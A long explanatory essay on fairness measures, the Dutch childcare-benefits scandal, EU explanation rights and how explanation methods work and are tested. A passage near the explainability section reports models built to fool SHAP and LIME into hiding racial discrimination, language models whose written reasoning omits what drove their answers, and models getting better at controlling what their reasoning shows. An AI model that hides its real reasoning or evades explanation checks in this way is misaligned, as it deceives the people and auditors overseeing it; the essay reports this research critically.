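Some American courts use a tool called COMPAS when deciding whom to release before trial. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely the police are to arrest them again. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests and concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020) reprints the figures. Among people with no new arrest, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had a "higher risk" label. Among those with a new arrest, 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants had a "lower risk" label.

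The company that sells COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. ProPublica's own figures support this, since they imply that about 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with a "higher risk" label had a new arrest. The two sides were using different measures of fairness:

- Equal precision: of the people the system flags, the same share in each group really has the property it looks for. Precision is another name for the positive predictive value.
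- Equal false-positive rates: of the people without the property, the system wrongly flags the same share in each group.
- Equal false-negative rates: of the people with the property, the system misses the same share in each group.

A caseworker reading a flag will care most about precision, because it indicates how likely the flag is to be correct. An honest claimant will care more about the false-positive rate, and a septic patient about the false-negative rate.

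### Why the measures conflict

A system can rarely satisfy all three measures because the base rate, the share of a group that has the property, usually differs between groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) derived the conflict from a formula that can be reached in a few steps. The derivation uses a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, precision PPV and false-negative rate FNR.

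1. In this group, *N* × *p* people have the property, and the system correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) of them.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false ones. At a precision of 0.8, that is one false flag for every four correct ones.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of false flags. Dividing that by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people without the property gives the false-positive rate.

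false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false-negative rate, only the first fraction can differ, and it rises with the base rate. Suppose the housing-benefit tool has a precision of 0.8 and a false-negative rate of 0.2 in groups A and B, but 50% of the applicants in group A are ineligible and 20% in group B.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
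|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 500 | 200 |
| Ineligible and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Ineligible but missed | 100 | 40 |
| Eligible | 500 | 800 |
| Eligible but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An eligible applicant in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly refused as one in group B, though a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. If the authority cut group A's false-positive rate to 5% without missing more ineligible applicants, precision in group A would rise to 94% and no longer match group B's. This would also require a better model, because with the present one the authority could only raise the threshold for group A and miss more ineligible applicants.

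The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the system makes no mistakes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores. Except in those two cases, no scoring method can meet all three of these conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people with the property being predicted, and the same average score in both groups for people without it. The result applies to human judges as much as to software.

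The formula also helps the board see when a gap has another cause. If 5% of both medical and surgical patients have sepsis, base rates cannot explain why the alarm misses so many surgical cases. The alarm is worse for surgical patients, and the supplier should try to fix it.

### What critics reply

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the measures don't need to match exactly between groups. They counted the combinations of error rates and precision that are arithmetically possible when each measure may differ slightly between groups. With a tolerance of five percentage points, they found many combinations as long as the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart. They report that base-rate gaps of 10 to 15 points are common in practice.

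This is encouraging for uses such as predicting employment, where base rates are near 50%. It is less encouraging for rare conditions, because the formula depends on the ratio *p*/(1 − *p*), which roughly doubles when a base rate goes from 5% to 10%. If sepsis were twice as common in one group as in another, the alarm's precision would be 47% in the first and 30% in the second, even with identical error rates. In their tests on real data, Bell and colleagues also searched for suitable selections of people whose outcomes they already knew, so a developer who has to predict the outcomes may not find a model that does as well.

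Long argues that equal false-positive rates have nothing to do with fairness. For example, suppose a caving trip is unsafe for people over six feet tall, and the organiser has to guess heights from stride length. The guesses are equally reliable for both sexes, but more men are tall, so the organiser wrongly excludes a larger share of the men who would have fitted. To equalise the rates, the organiser would have to exclude some women while admitting men who are just as likely to be too tall. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows the same effect in simulated data for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. The false-positive rates matched, at 26.9%, only when the threshold for the group with the lower base rate was reduced to a risk of 30%, below the other group's threshold.

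Long holds that a fair procedure sets the right threshold by giving proper weight to the interests of everyone who might suffer from a wrong decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, similarly prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risks alike. But they warn that calibration is a weak guarantee. A bank could judge applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history, and so refuse creditworthy people in poor areas, while its scores could still be calibrated for each ethnic group.

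These are good arguments against forcing error rates to match, but they assume the recorded base rates are accurate. COMPAS predicts arrests, and police may arrest black people more often than white people for the same minor offence. A score can then be calibrated to arrests and still overstate how often black defendants reoffend. Similarly, if doctors in a hospital tend to overlook sepsis in one group, those patients' records will show less sepsis than there was, and an alarm that misses the same cases will look accurate. When the board tests the alarm by group, it should therefore have clinicians review a sample of records from every group instead of relying on recorded diagnoses.

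None of the measures determines how large a gap is acceptable. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) observes that statistical criteria give little guidance on this because they ignore context, and that organisations can also change the consequences of a classification. Changing the consequences may be the most useful response. For example, the benefits authority could respond to a flag by phoning the applicant for a missing document. The false-positive rates in groups A and B would still be 20% and 5%, but an eligible applicant flagged by mistake would have to answer a phone call rather than go without the money for rent.

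### The Dutch childcare-benefits case

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare-benefit claims for checking. It often treated small mistakes as fraud and demanded repayment of years of benefits. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), it falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, mostly on low incomes and disproportionately from ethnic minorities. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

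According to the privacy association IAPP, the Dutch tax office's risk model used a few dozen indicators and learned from examples of correct and incorrect claims. Amnesty's researchers found that Dutch citizenship was one of the inputs and that applicants without it received higher risk scores (Dutch News, *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling*, 2021). The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office should have removed records of second nationalities in 2014 but still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018 (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). The authority called the processing unlawful and discriminatory, and in November 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of data-protection fines, the tax office did not need these data to assess claims, fight organised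 fraud or score risk.

People as well as software contributed to the failure. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that an internal investigation found managers had told staff to use people's nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud. A separate fraud blacklist also fed into the benefits model. An article reposted by the AI Incident Database says that people on the list received higher risk scores, and that a parliamentary report found institutional bias and concluded that officials had misled parliament.

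The tax office says it stopped using second nationality in the model in October 2018, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Deleting a field does not remove the bias if other inputs act as proxies for it, as a postcode can for ethnicity. The training examples can also carry bias. If officials mostly investigate people with foreign names, they will mostly find mistakes in those people's claims, and a model trained on the results will direct officials back to the same families.

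To detect this, an authority would have to compare how often the model flags correct claims from each group. It cannot do so from its investigation files, because nobody has checked the claims that the model passed. The authority should therefore also check a random sample of all claims. This would take some staff time, but it would show whom the model wrongly flags and what it misses, and provide less skewed training data.

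Reform has been slow. In its annual report for 2023, the data protection authority concluded that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risks discrimination.

### Privacy against bias testing

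The Dutch regulator fined the tax office for holding data on nationality, but testing a model for bias by nationality requires such data. These requirements are compatible if the data stay out of the model and only the people who run the test, not caseworkers, can see them.

EU data-protection law is strictest about "special categories" of data. *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists them, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex, age and nationality are not on the list, so the board can test the alarm by sex and age under the ordinary rules. It needs a specific legal basis to test by ethnicity.

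The European Union widened that basis in July 2026, when it replaced an earlier provision of the AI Act with Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems could already use special categories of data to find and correct bias where strictly necessary. Deployers such as the hospital now can too, as can providers and deployers of other AI systems, if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm basic rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. All of them must meet six conditions:

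- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and strong security protects the data, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes sooner.
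- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have sufficed.

The EU's data protection bodies had wanted a narrower rule, limited to cases where the risk of harm from bias is "demonstrably serious", according to CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate*. Their caution is understandable, since a leaked file of patients' ethnicities could do great damage. But a strict version of their rule could have blocked the most needed tests, because an organisation often cannot demonstrate serious bias until it has tested for it.

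The ban on sharing creates a practical problem, because hospitals most need to combine results for small groups. Each hospital could run the same test on its own patients and share only the totals, such as "41 of 50 septic patients detected". Very small totals can still identify someone, so the hospitals should agree on a minimum size for any total they share. They should also keep the totals and the test code after deleting the personal data, so others can check the result later.

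Article 4a allows hospitals to test for bias but does not require it. The provider's duty to look for bias starts late, so the board should require tests by group in the purchase contract.

### Openness against security

Publishing details of a system can help people attack or cheat it. The grid controller's operator has good reason to keep network addresses, passwords and unrepaired flaws secret. The benefits authority might reasonably hide a rule that applicants could evade by rewording a form.

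Secrecy about a design is a weak defence because designs leak. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked. Security also didn't justify hiding the Dutch model's use of citizenship. Applicants can't change their citizenship to fool a model, so disclosure would not have helped cheats, and it would have let honest families challenge the practice much earlier.

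Organisations can settle most of these conflicts by giving the public and assessors different information. The public should be able to find out what a system is for, what kinds of data it uses, how often it makes mistakes for each group and how to appeal. Assessors need the model and the full test records, under a duty of confidentiality. An organisation that withholds something from the public should be able to describe the attack that disclosing it would make easier.

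### Deciding and recording a trade-off

Policy lists do not rank the properties they require, so when these conflict, someone has to choose between them within the limits set by law. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concluded that trustworthiness is a contested notion shaped by those with the power to define it. This is a reason to be careful about who makes the choice. A supplier knows what its software can do but profits from the sale, so it should set out the options and leave the choice to the organisation that will answer for the results.

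*Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) sketches how to write such choices into design documents, with a named role for each. In its example, a tool for screening job applications, the human resources department defines how the tool ranks applicants and a legal expert validates the documents. The proposal is untested, and the example leaves out the job applicants, who have the most to lose from a bad ranking.

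For the hospital, the surgical patients pose the most urgent choice. The supplier might offer a lower threshold for surgical wards until it has a better model. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 admissions are surgical, and the lower threshold would detect 80 of the 100 septic surgical patients, up from 60, but raise false alerts there from 190 to 475 a year. The hospital would then have 1,235 false alerts in all, although its own claim allows at most 1,000. A one-page record of the decision could look like this:

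| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Conflict | Similar detection on all wards, against the limit of 1,000 false alerts a year |
| Options | Keep the threshold; lower it on surgical wards; keep it and add nursing checks there |
| Evidence | One year's silent trial, with all three measures for each group and their margins of error |
| People consulted | Surgical nurses, patients' representatives, the supplier, the data protection officer |
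| Decision | The board lowers the threshold and raises the limit to 1,300 |
| Reason | 20 more septic patients detected, at a cost of about 14 extra false alerts for each |
| Who bears the cost | Surgical patients who have unnecessary blood tests, and the nurses who take them |
| Review | After six months, or when the supplier changes the model |

The record should include all three measures because, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out, a single measure can hide the trade-off. The board should also have chosen its main measure, the target and the threshold before the trial. Setting a different threshold for each ward is ordinary medical practice, but doing so for each ethnic group would be much harder to defend because it could itself be unlawful discrimination. The board would need legal advice before considering it.

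Patients' representatives may still disagree with the decision. They can use the record to argue that 14 extra blood tests for each septic patient found are too many, or that extra nursing checks would have found the same patients with fewer blood tests. The board should answer them in writing and keep the power to change the threshold back.

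## Choosing what to explain, to whom and by what method

The board can explain why it lowered the threshold on surgical wards, because people made that decision and recorded their reasons. Explaining why the alarm flagged the patient in bed 12 is harder, because version 4.1 combines dozens of readings in ways that nobody can follow directly. Any explanation of an alert has to come from a separate method, and different methods suit different purposes, so the board should decide who needs an explanation, and what for, before it looks at what the supplier offers.

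### Who needs an explanation, and what for

Developers need explanations that help them find faults. Epic's sepsis model probably picked up on doctors' own suspicions, which a developer could discover by checking which inputs raise the score across thousands of patients, but would be unlikely to see in the explanation of a single alert. A nurse has a minute or two to decide whether to follow an alert, and learning that the pulse reading is six hours old is more useful than a ranking of every input. Someone refused housing benefit wants to know whether the authority got a fact wrong. After a blackout, an investigator has to work out, second by second, what information the grid controller received and what it did.

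| Person | Task | What they need | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find faults | The inputs that drive the score across many patients, and where errors cluster | An interpretable model, or feature attribution over thousands of cases |
| Nurse | Follow or override an alert | The main readings behind it, their age, and how often similar alerts were right | A short list of readings, with similar past patients |
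| Benefits applicant | Contest a refusal | The facts the authority used, and which change would have altered the result | A counterfactual, with its limits |
| Accident investigator | Reconstruct events | The inputs, software version, outputs, and what staff saw and did | Logs and a stored copy of the software |

If the operator has replaced the controller's software since the blackout, an explanation from the new version may not match what the old version did. Investigators therefore need operators to keep old software versions as well as logs.

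Suppliers often build explanations without such a purpose in mind. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Hoffman of 34 explainable systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most gave shallow explanations. Systems that let users explore and adapt them contributed most to understanding, but they were the rarest.

### How the methods work

An interpretable model's calculation is itself the explanation of its output. A nurse who sees that a scorecard gave a patient five points for fever and low blood pressure can check both readings and may notice that the blood-pressure cuff had slipped. This advantage disappears if the scorecard has 300 rules or if its inputs mean nothing to the reader. As Afroogh and colleagues point out, a doctor can find a model opaque even when its programmers understand it.

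Opaque models need post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has run. One such method, feature attribution, divides an output among the inputs, for example by crediting part of a patient's risk score to a fast pulse. For images, the explanation is usually a heat map that colours the areas that most influenced the output.

A counterfactual describes a similar case in which the result would have been different. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender's software that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank, and suggests increasing the balance to $14,000. The applicant plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34, assuming that the advice will still hold then and that saving even more could only help. Both assumptions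 may be wrong, because a complex model may approve a 32-year-old with $14,000 but refuse a 34-year-old with the same sum, or refuse someone with $15,000.

Günther and colleagues propose that explanation providers test these assumptions and print the results on an "explanation card". They made one for a simple model trained on German credit data. According to the card, the applicant should save 100 Deutschmarks, but this advice holds only if they do not open a checking account. A new job or another dependant could also change the result. The card makes the model look rather arbitrary, which an applicant or a regulator would want to know.

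An explanation can also be a set of similar past cases. The alarm could show a nurse the 20 past patients whose readings were closest to those of the patient in bed 12, and report that six of them had sepsis. This is easy to understand and gives the nurse a sense of how often such alerts are right. But someone has to define "closest". A definition that ignores recent surgery could match the patient with 20 people whose fast pulse had different causes.

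### A Shapley attribution for the alarm

The most popular attribution method, SHAP, adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the alarm uses only two inputs, heart rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. For the patient in bed 12, it gives these estimates:

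| Inputs available | Estimated risk of sepsis |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| Lactate only | 15% |
| Heart rate only | 10% |
| Both | 30% |

The method adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

1. If lactate comes first, it raises the estimate from 5% to 15%, a contribution of 10 points. Heart rate then raises it from 15% to 30%, contributing 15.
2. If heart rate comes first, it raises the estimate from 5% to 10%, contributing 5 points. Lactate then raises it from 10% to 30%, contributing 20.
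3. Lactate's average is (10 + 20) ÷ 2 = 15 points, and heart rate's is (15 + 5) ÷ 2 = 10 points.

The two attributions add up to 25 percentage points, the difference between 5% and 30%. In general, the estimate for a patient equals the average estimate plus one attribution for each input. With 20 inputs, an exact calculation must evaluate more than a million combinations, so software usually approximates the attributions.

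Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the common version of SHAP fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the results. The attributions therefore depend on which patients the supplier chose for comparison. A fast pulse may stand out against all admissions but not against patients who have just had surgery. Substituting values can also produce combinations of readings that no real patient would have, and the model's estimates for these may be meaningless.

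The result is easy to misread even when the calculation is exact. Suppose a second alarm estimates 5% with neither input, 20% with lactate alone, 15% with heart rate alone and 30% with both. Averaging gives lactate 15 points and heart rate 10, the same as for the first alarm. But without the lactate reading, the second alarm's estimate would fall to 15%, while the first alarm's would fall to 10%. In the first alarm, the two readings together raise the estimate by more than the sum of their separate effects, and the averaging hides this.

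Günther and colleagues show how such combinations can mislead a doctor. In one of their examples, a chart for a model that predicts heart disease shows attributions for age rising from younger to older patients. A doctor would naturally conclude that the model would give a particular patient a higher risk if that patient were older. But the estimate falls, because changing the patient's age also changes the attributions of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise. A doctor can rely on the chart to predict the effect of a change in age only if the model is additive, meaning that each input's effect doesn't depend on the other inputs.

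Few complex models are additive overall, but some come close for a group of similar patients. Günther and colleagues' card for doctors checks this by varying the age of each of the 50 most similar patients and plotting the range of results. If the range is wide, the doctor should not read the chart as a forecast. Günther and colleagues also prove that a model is nearly additive within a group if each attribution hardly depends on the other inputs. The guarantee weakens as the number of inputs grows. If the other inputs shift each attribution by a standard deviation of one percentage point, the typical error is at most two points with two inputs, but could reach 20 points with 20 inputs.

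Even a perfect attribution describes only the alarm's calculation. The 15 points for lactate do not mean that lactate caused the infection or that lowering it would help. They do not show that the alert is correct either, since lactate also rises after a seizure. The attributions for a false alert add up just as neatly as those for a true one, and about 70% of the alarm's alerts are false.

### Whether an explanation is faithful

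A faithful explanation reports what in fact produced the output. It can be accurate without being complete. For example, the first alarm's estimate does drop from 30% to 10% without lactate, even though that statement leaves out the rest of the calculation. Afroogh and colleagues argue that a post-hoc explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because an explanation that matched the model completely would make the model interpretable, and nobody would then need the explanation. This shows only that a post-hoc explanation is incomplete. The argument is stronger against surrogates, which are simple models built to imitate a complex one, because a surrogate can produce the same answers by a different calculation.

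Developers can test faithfulness by changing the inputs that an explanation names and running the model again. If an explanation gives lactate as the main reason for an alert, changing the lactate value should affect the score more than changing a reading it ranks as unimportant. The test also helps developers choose between two explanation methods that name different inputs for the same alert.

Developers can also deliberately make an explanation method give misleading results. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race when they processed real people's records. Attribution software feeds a model many artificial records, and these models detected them and based their answers on a harmless feature instead. The resulting explanations largely concealed the role of race. An outside assessor of the benefits tool should therefore insist on testing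 the model itself, since a supplier could produce explanations that are reassuring but false.

Language models can explain their answers fluently, and many write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) cites work by Turpin showing that this reasoning can misrepresent what led to the answer. In one 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, the correct option in every sample question was "A". The models then chose "A" more often for new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

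More recent findings support this. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and found that models trained to reason at length often used a hint without mentioning it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

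Written reasons can still be useful if staff treat them as an argument to check. Suppose a language model summarises a patient's record and recommends a test for sepsis, citing a lactate result that the doctor had overlooked. The doctor can look up the result and judge whether it justifies the test, even if something else led the model to recommend it. An investigator who wants to know why the model missed sepsis in another patient can't rely on its written explanation, and has to rerun the model with altered records.

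### What the law requires

European data-protection law gives people the strongest right to an explanation. The right covers decisions that software makes on its own and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The leading case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that later referred the case, this information suggested that the customer was creditworthy, but the assessment had found the opposite.

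In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a court-appointed expert wanted the firm to disclose its mathematical formula, the value it gave the customer for each factor, and a list of other people's scores for comparison. The Court of Justice of the European Union held instead that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this requirement, but a firm can't refuse to explain because its system is complicated. The explanation is meant to let people state their view and contest the decision.

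The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal matter, since a plausible story about a credit score would not describe the procedure the firm applied. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and Günther and colleagues' loan example shows how a correct one can mislead. A careful lender would also say how long its advice is likely to hold and what could make it invalid.

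Firms often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling requires a firm that makes this objection to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

The AI Act adds two provisions. The first, Article 13, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as the hospital, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). The supplier's instructions must include, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output. Article 13 does not require an interpretable model or an explanation beside each alert. A supplier could probably comply by providing a clear manual that explains what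 a score means, how reliable it is and when to ignore it.

The current text in the European Commission's *Article 86* entitles affected people to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies if the deployer used the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or basic rights. Article 86 excludes one area of the annex, critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

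The three example systems fare very differently under these rules:

- An applicant for housing benefit has the best protection. Article 86 covers decisions in which a caseworker uses the tool's recommendation, and data-protection law covers fully automated refusals. The Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself count as an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. An authority whose caseworkers accept nearly every recommendation may therefore fall under data-protection law too.
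- A patient has no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a sepsis alert, because the alarm is high-risk as a medical device. The answer could change if the supplier also sold the alarm for sorting emergency patients by urgency, which is on the list. Patients can of course still ask their doctors why they need a blood test.
- A household that loses power has no right under Article 86 to learn why the grid controller disconnected its district.

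Excluding critical infrastructure is easier to defend for individual explanations than for public ones. A controller that chooses which districts lose power in a storm doesn't assess anyone personally, and sending thousands of people separate letters about its choice would add little. But residents of a district that loses power in every storm have as much reason to complain as an applicant who is always turned down. The operator should publish how the controller chooses and let an independent body review the results.

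The present effect of Article 86 is uncertain. The European Union did not change or postpone the article when it amended the Act in July 2026, so on paper the right has existed since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the rules that determine which listed systems are high-risk start only in December 2027. Until then, an authority could argue that no system falls under the article, so applicants would be wise to cite data-protection law as well.

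In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidance to say that deployers should explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and promptly give reasons if they refuse to explain one. BEUC also wants explanations to help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator.

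The proposal to give people explanations without waiting for a request is sensible, because people who don't know that software was involved won't ask. The hope that an individual explanation will expose biased data is less realistic. A faithful explanation could have shown Dutch parents that the tax office's model used their citizenship. But if a model used only postcodes and still flagged immigrant families more often, parents couldn't have learned this from their own explanations, because the pattern appears only when someone compares many families.

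### Whether trust needs explanation

Studies of attitudes give some support to the policy premise that explanations build trust. Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Most of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, so we can infer little from the result about whether the systems deserved it. Factors other than explainability also affect trust. In Vienna, residents who tried a tool for calculating their carbon footprint paid little attention to how it worked, and trusted it largely because researchers, rather than a company, had built it.

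Experiments can test whether explanations help people to follow correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Philosophers and computer scientists have mostly argued instead about whether anyone can be justified in relying on a system that nobody understands.

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin advises against using opaque models and explaining their outputs afterwards when the stakes are high. She argues that such explanations are often unfaithful to the model, and that opaque models are often no more accurate than simple ones. For data in neat columns, such as age or blood pressure, simple models frequently do about as well. For example, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS, the commercial tool that ProPublica investigated.

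The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never met the standard of explanation that critics set for AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and rightly, because it worked. Convincing explanations have also misled them. Drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats seemed an obvious treatment after a heart attack, until a trial in the late 1980s found that some of them increased deaths. London concludes that careful tests of accuracy are a better guide than a plausible account of the mechanism.

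Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma provide a theoretical basis for this position in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that people are justified in believing an opaque system's results if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from technical checks, tests of whether results hold up when conditions change, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán and Jongsma add that a reliable result does not determine what to do. For example, an alarm may correctly detect sepsis in a dying patient, but the patient may not want treatment.

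*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger. Testing the model on past records would not have revealed the problem, since the rule would have improved its score. The researchers caught it because they could read the rule.

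London, Durán and Jongsma could correctly answer that a test on old records was the wrong test, and that a proper trial would measure what happens to patients when staff act on the model. But such a trial might have harmed patients with asthma before it revealed the problem. Reading the model first, where possible, is cheaper and safer. Rudin's argument is weaker for X-rays or doctors' letters, where simple models often can't match complex ones. If an opaque model finds many more tumours in a well-run trial, refusing to use it because nobody can follow its calculation would also lead to deaths.

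*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, rejects the compromise of keeping an opaque model and explaining each result to the doctor. A heat map may show that part of a lung influenced a diagnosis without showing whether the model responded to a tumour or to a shadow. The method then "relies on humans to decide what a given explanation might mean" (quoted by Günther and colleagues), and people tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing instead, but still see a role for explanations in studying how a model behaves overall.

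Ghassemi also contributed, with nearly 50 others, to a paper by Afroogh and colleagues that extends the criticism beyond medicine. They want experts in each field to certify a system's performance against real outcomes, without requiring an explanation of how it works internally. People could then rely on the system much as they rely on a certified lift.

The best reply to these critics is that an explanation can come with its limits stated, as on Günther and colleagues' cards. A doctor who sees that a chart does not hold for a patient can ignore it. But Günther and colleagues have yet to test whether the cards reduce misreadings, and a ward nurse with an alert to answer may not have time to read one. Another reply is that certification sometimes doesn't help the person who needs an explanation. An applicant wrongly flagged by the benefits tool gains nothing from knowing that the tool is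 usually right, and needs to find out which fact to correct.

Neither side shows that an AI system must be explained to deserve trust, or that good test results make explanation unnecessary. A nurse can reasonably rely on an opaque alarm that has performed well on similar wards, as long as someone keeps checking it. Explanations are needed where tests can repeat a mistake in the data, as in the asthma example, and where someone has to contest a decision or investigate a failure.

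The hospital can test Rudin's claim on the sepsis alarm with little extra work, because the supplier already has to measure the performance of the simple scorecard used when the laboratory connection fails. Suppose the scorecard detects 76% of septic patients at the same rate of false alerts. The opaque model would find 20 more septic patients a year, and the board would have good reason to buy it. If the difference were two patients, the board should prefer the scorecard, because nurses can check it at the bedside.

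## Testing whether explanations help people rely on the system correctly

A nurse who can check the alarm's reasons at the bedside may not do so, and the reasons may make the alert more convincing whether or not it is right. Before the hospital's board decides what to put on the screen, it should find out whether explanations help nurses follow the alarm when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Researchers have run dozens of experiments comparing people who get advice from an AI system with people who get the same advice and an explanation. On average, the explanations improved decisions very little, and in several experiments people who saw them accepted more of the system's mistakes.

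### Why a trust questionnaire is the wrong test

A questionnaire about trust records how nurses feel about the alarm, not what they do when it makes a mistake. A supplier who surveyed nurses with and without explanations could probably report that explanations raised trust a little. Atf and Lewis reported a "moderate" correlation between explainability and trust, but it was 0.196 (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The scale used in their paper classes any correlation below 0.3 as weak. Differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the differences in trust.

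Suppose nurses review 100 old patient records and decide whether each patient had sepsis. A program gives a yes-or-no answer for each record, and 80 of its answers are right. One group of nurses sees only the answers, and another also sees explanations.

| Per 100 records | Answers only | Answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
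| Decisions that agree with the program | 72 | 86 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 78 |

Since only two answers are possible, a nurse who rejects a wrong answer decides correctly. The nurses without explanations therefore get 64 + 12 = 76 records right and those with explanations get 72 + 6 = 78, while the program alone gets 80. Explanations raise agreement with the program by 14 points but accuracy by only two, and they nearly double the number of errors the nurses accept.

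In a questionnaire, nurses would probably report more trust in the program when it gives explanations, because they agree with it more often. With explanations, they follow eight more right answers and six more wrong ones, which improves accuracy slightly but may not reduce harm. If following a wrong answer does over a third more harm than rejecting a right one, the explanations increase harm overall.

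### How researchers measure appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance by what people did. They found no agreed set of measures. These are the most common:

- Agreement fraction: the share of all decisions that match the system's output.
- Switch fraction: the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer.
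- Overreliance: the share of wrong outputs that people follow.
- Underreliance: the share of right outputs that people reject.
- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the system was right, the share in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the system was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

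Agreement and switching measure how much people rely on a system, but not whether they should. Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced the two relative measures in 2023 to separate good switches from bad ones. To calculate them, researchers need each person's decision before and after seeing the advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected both.

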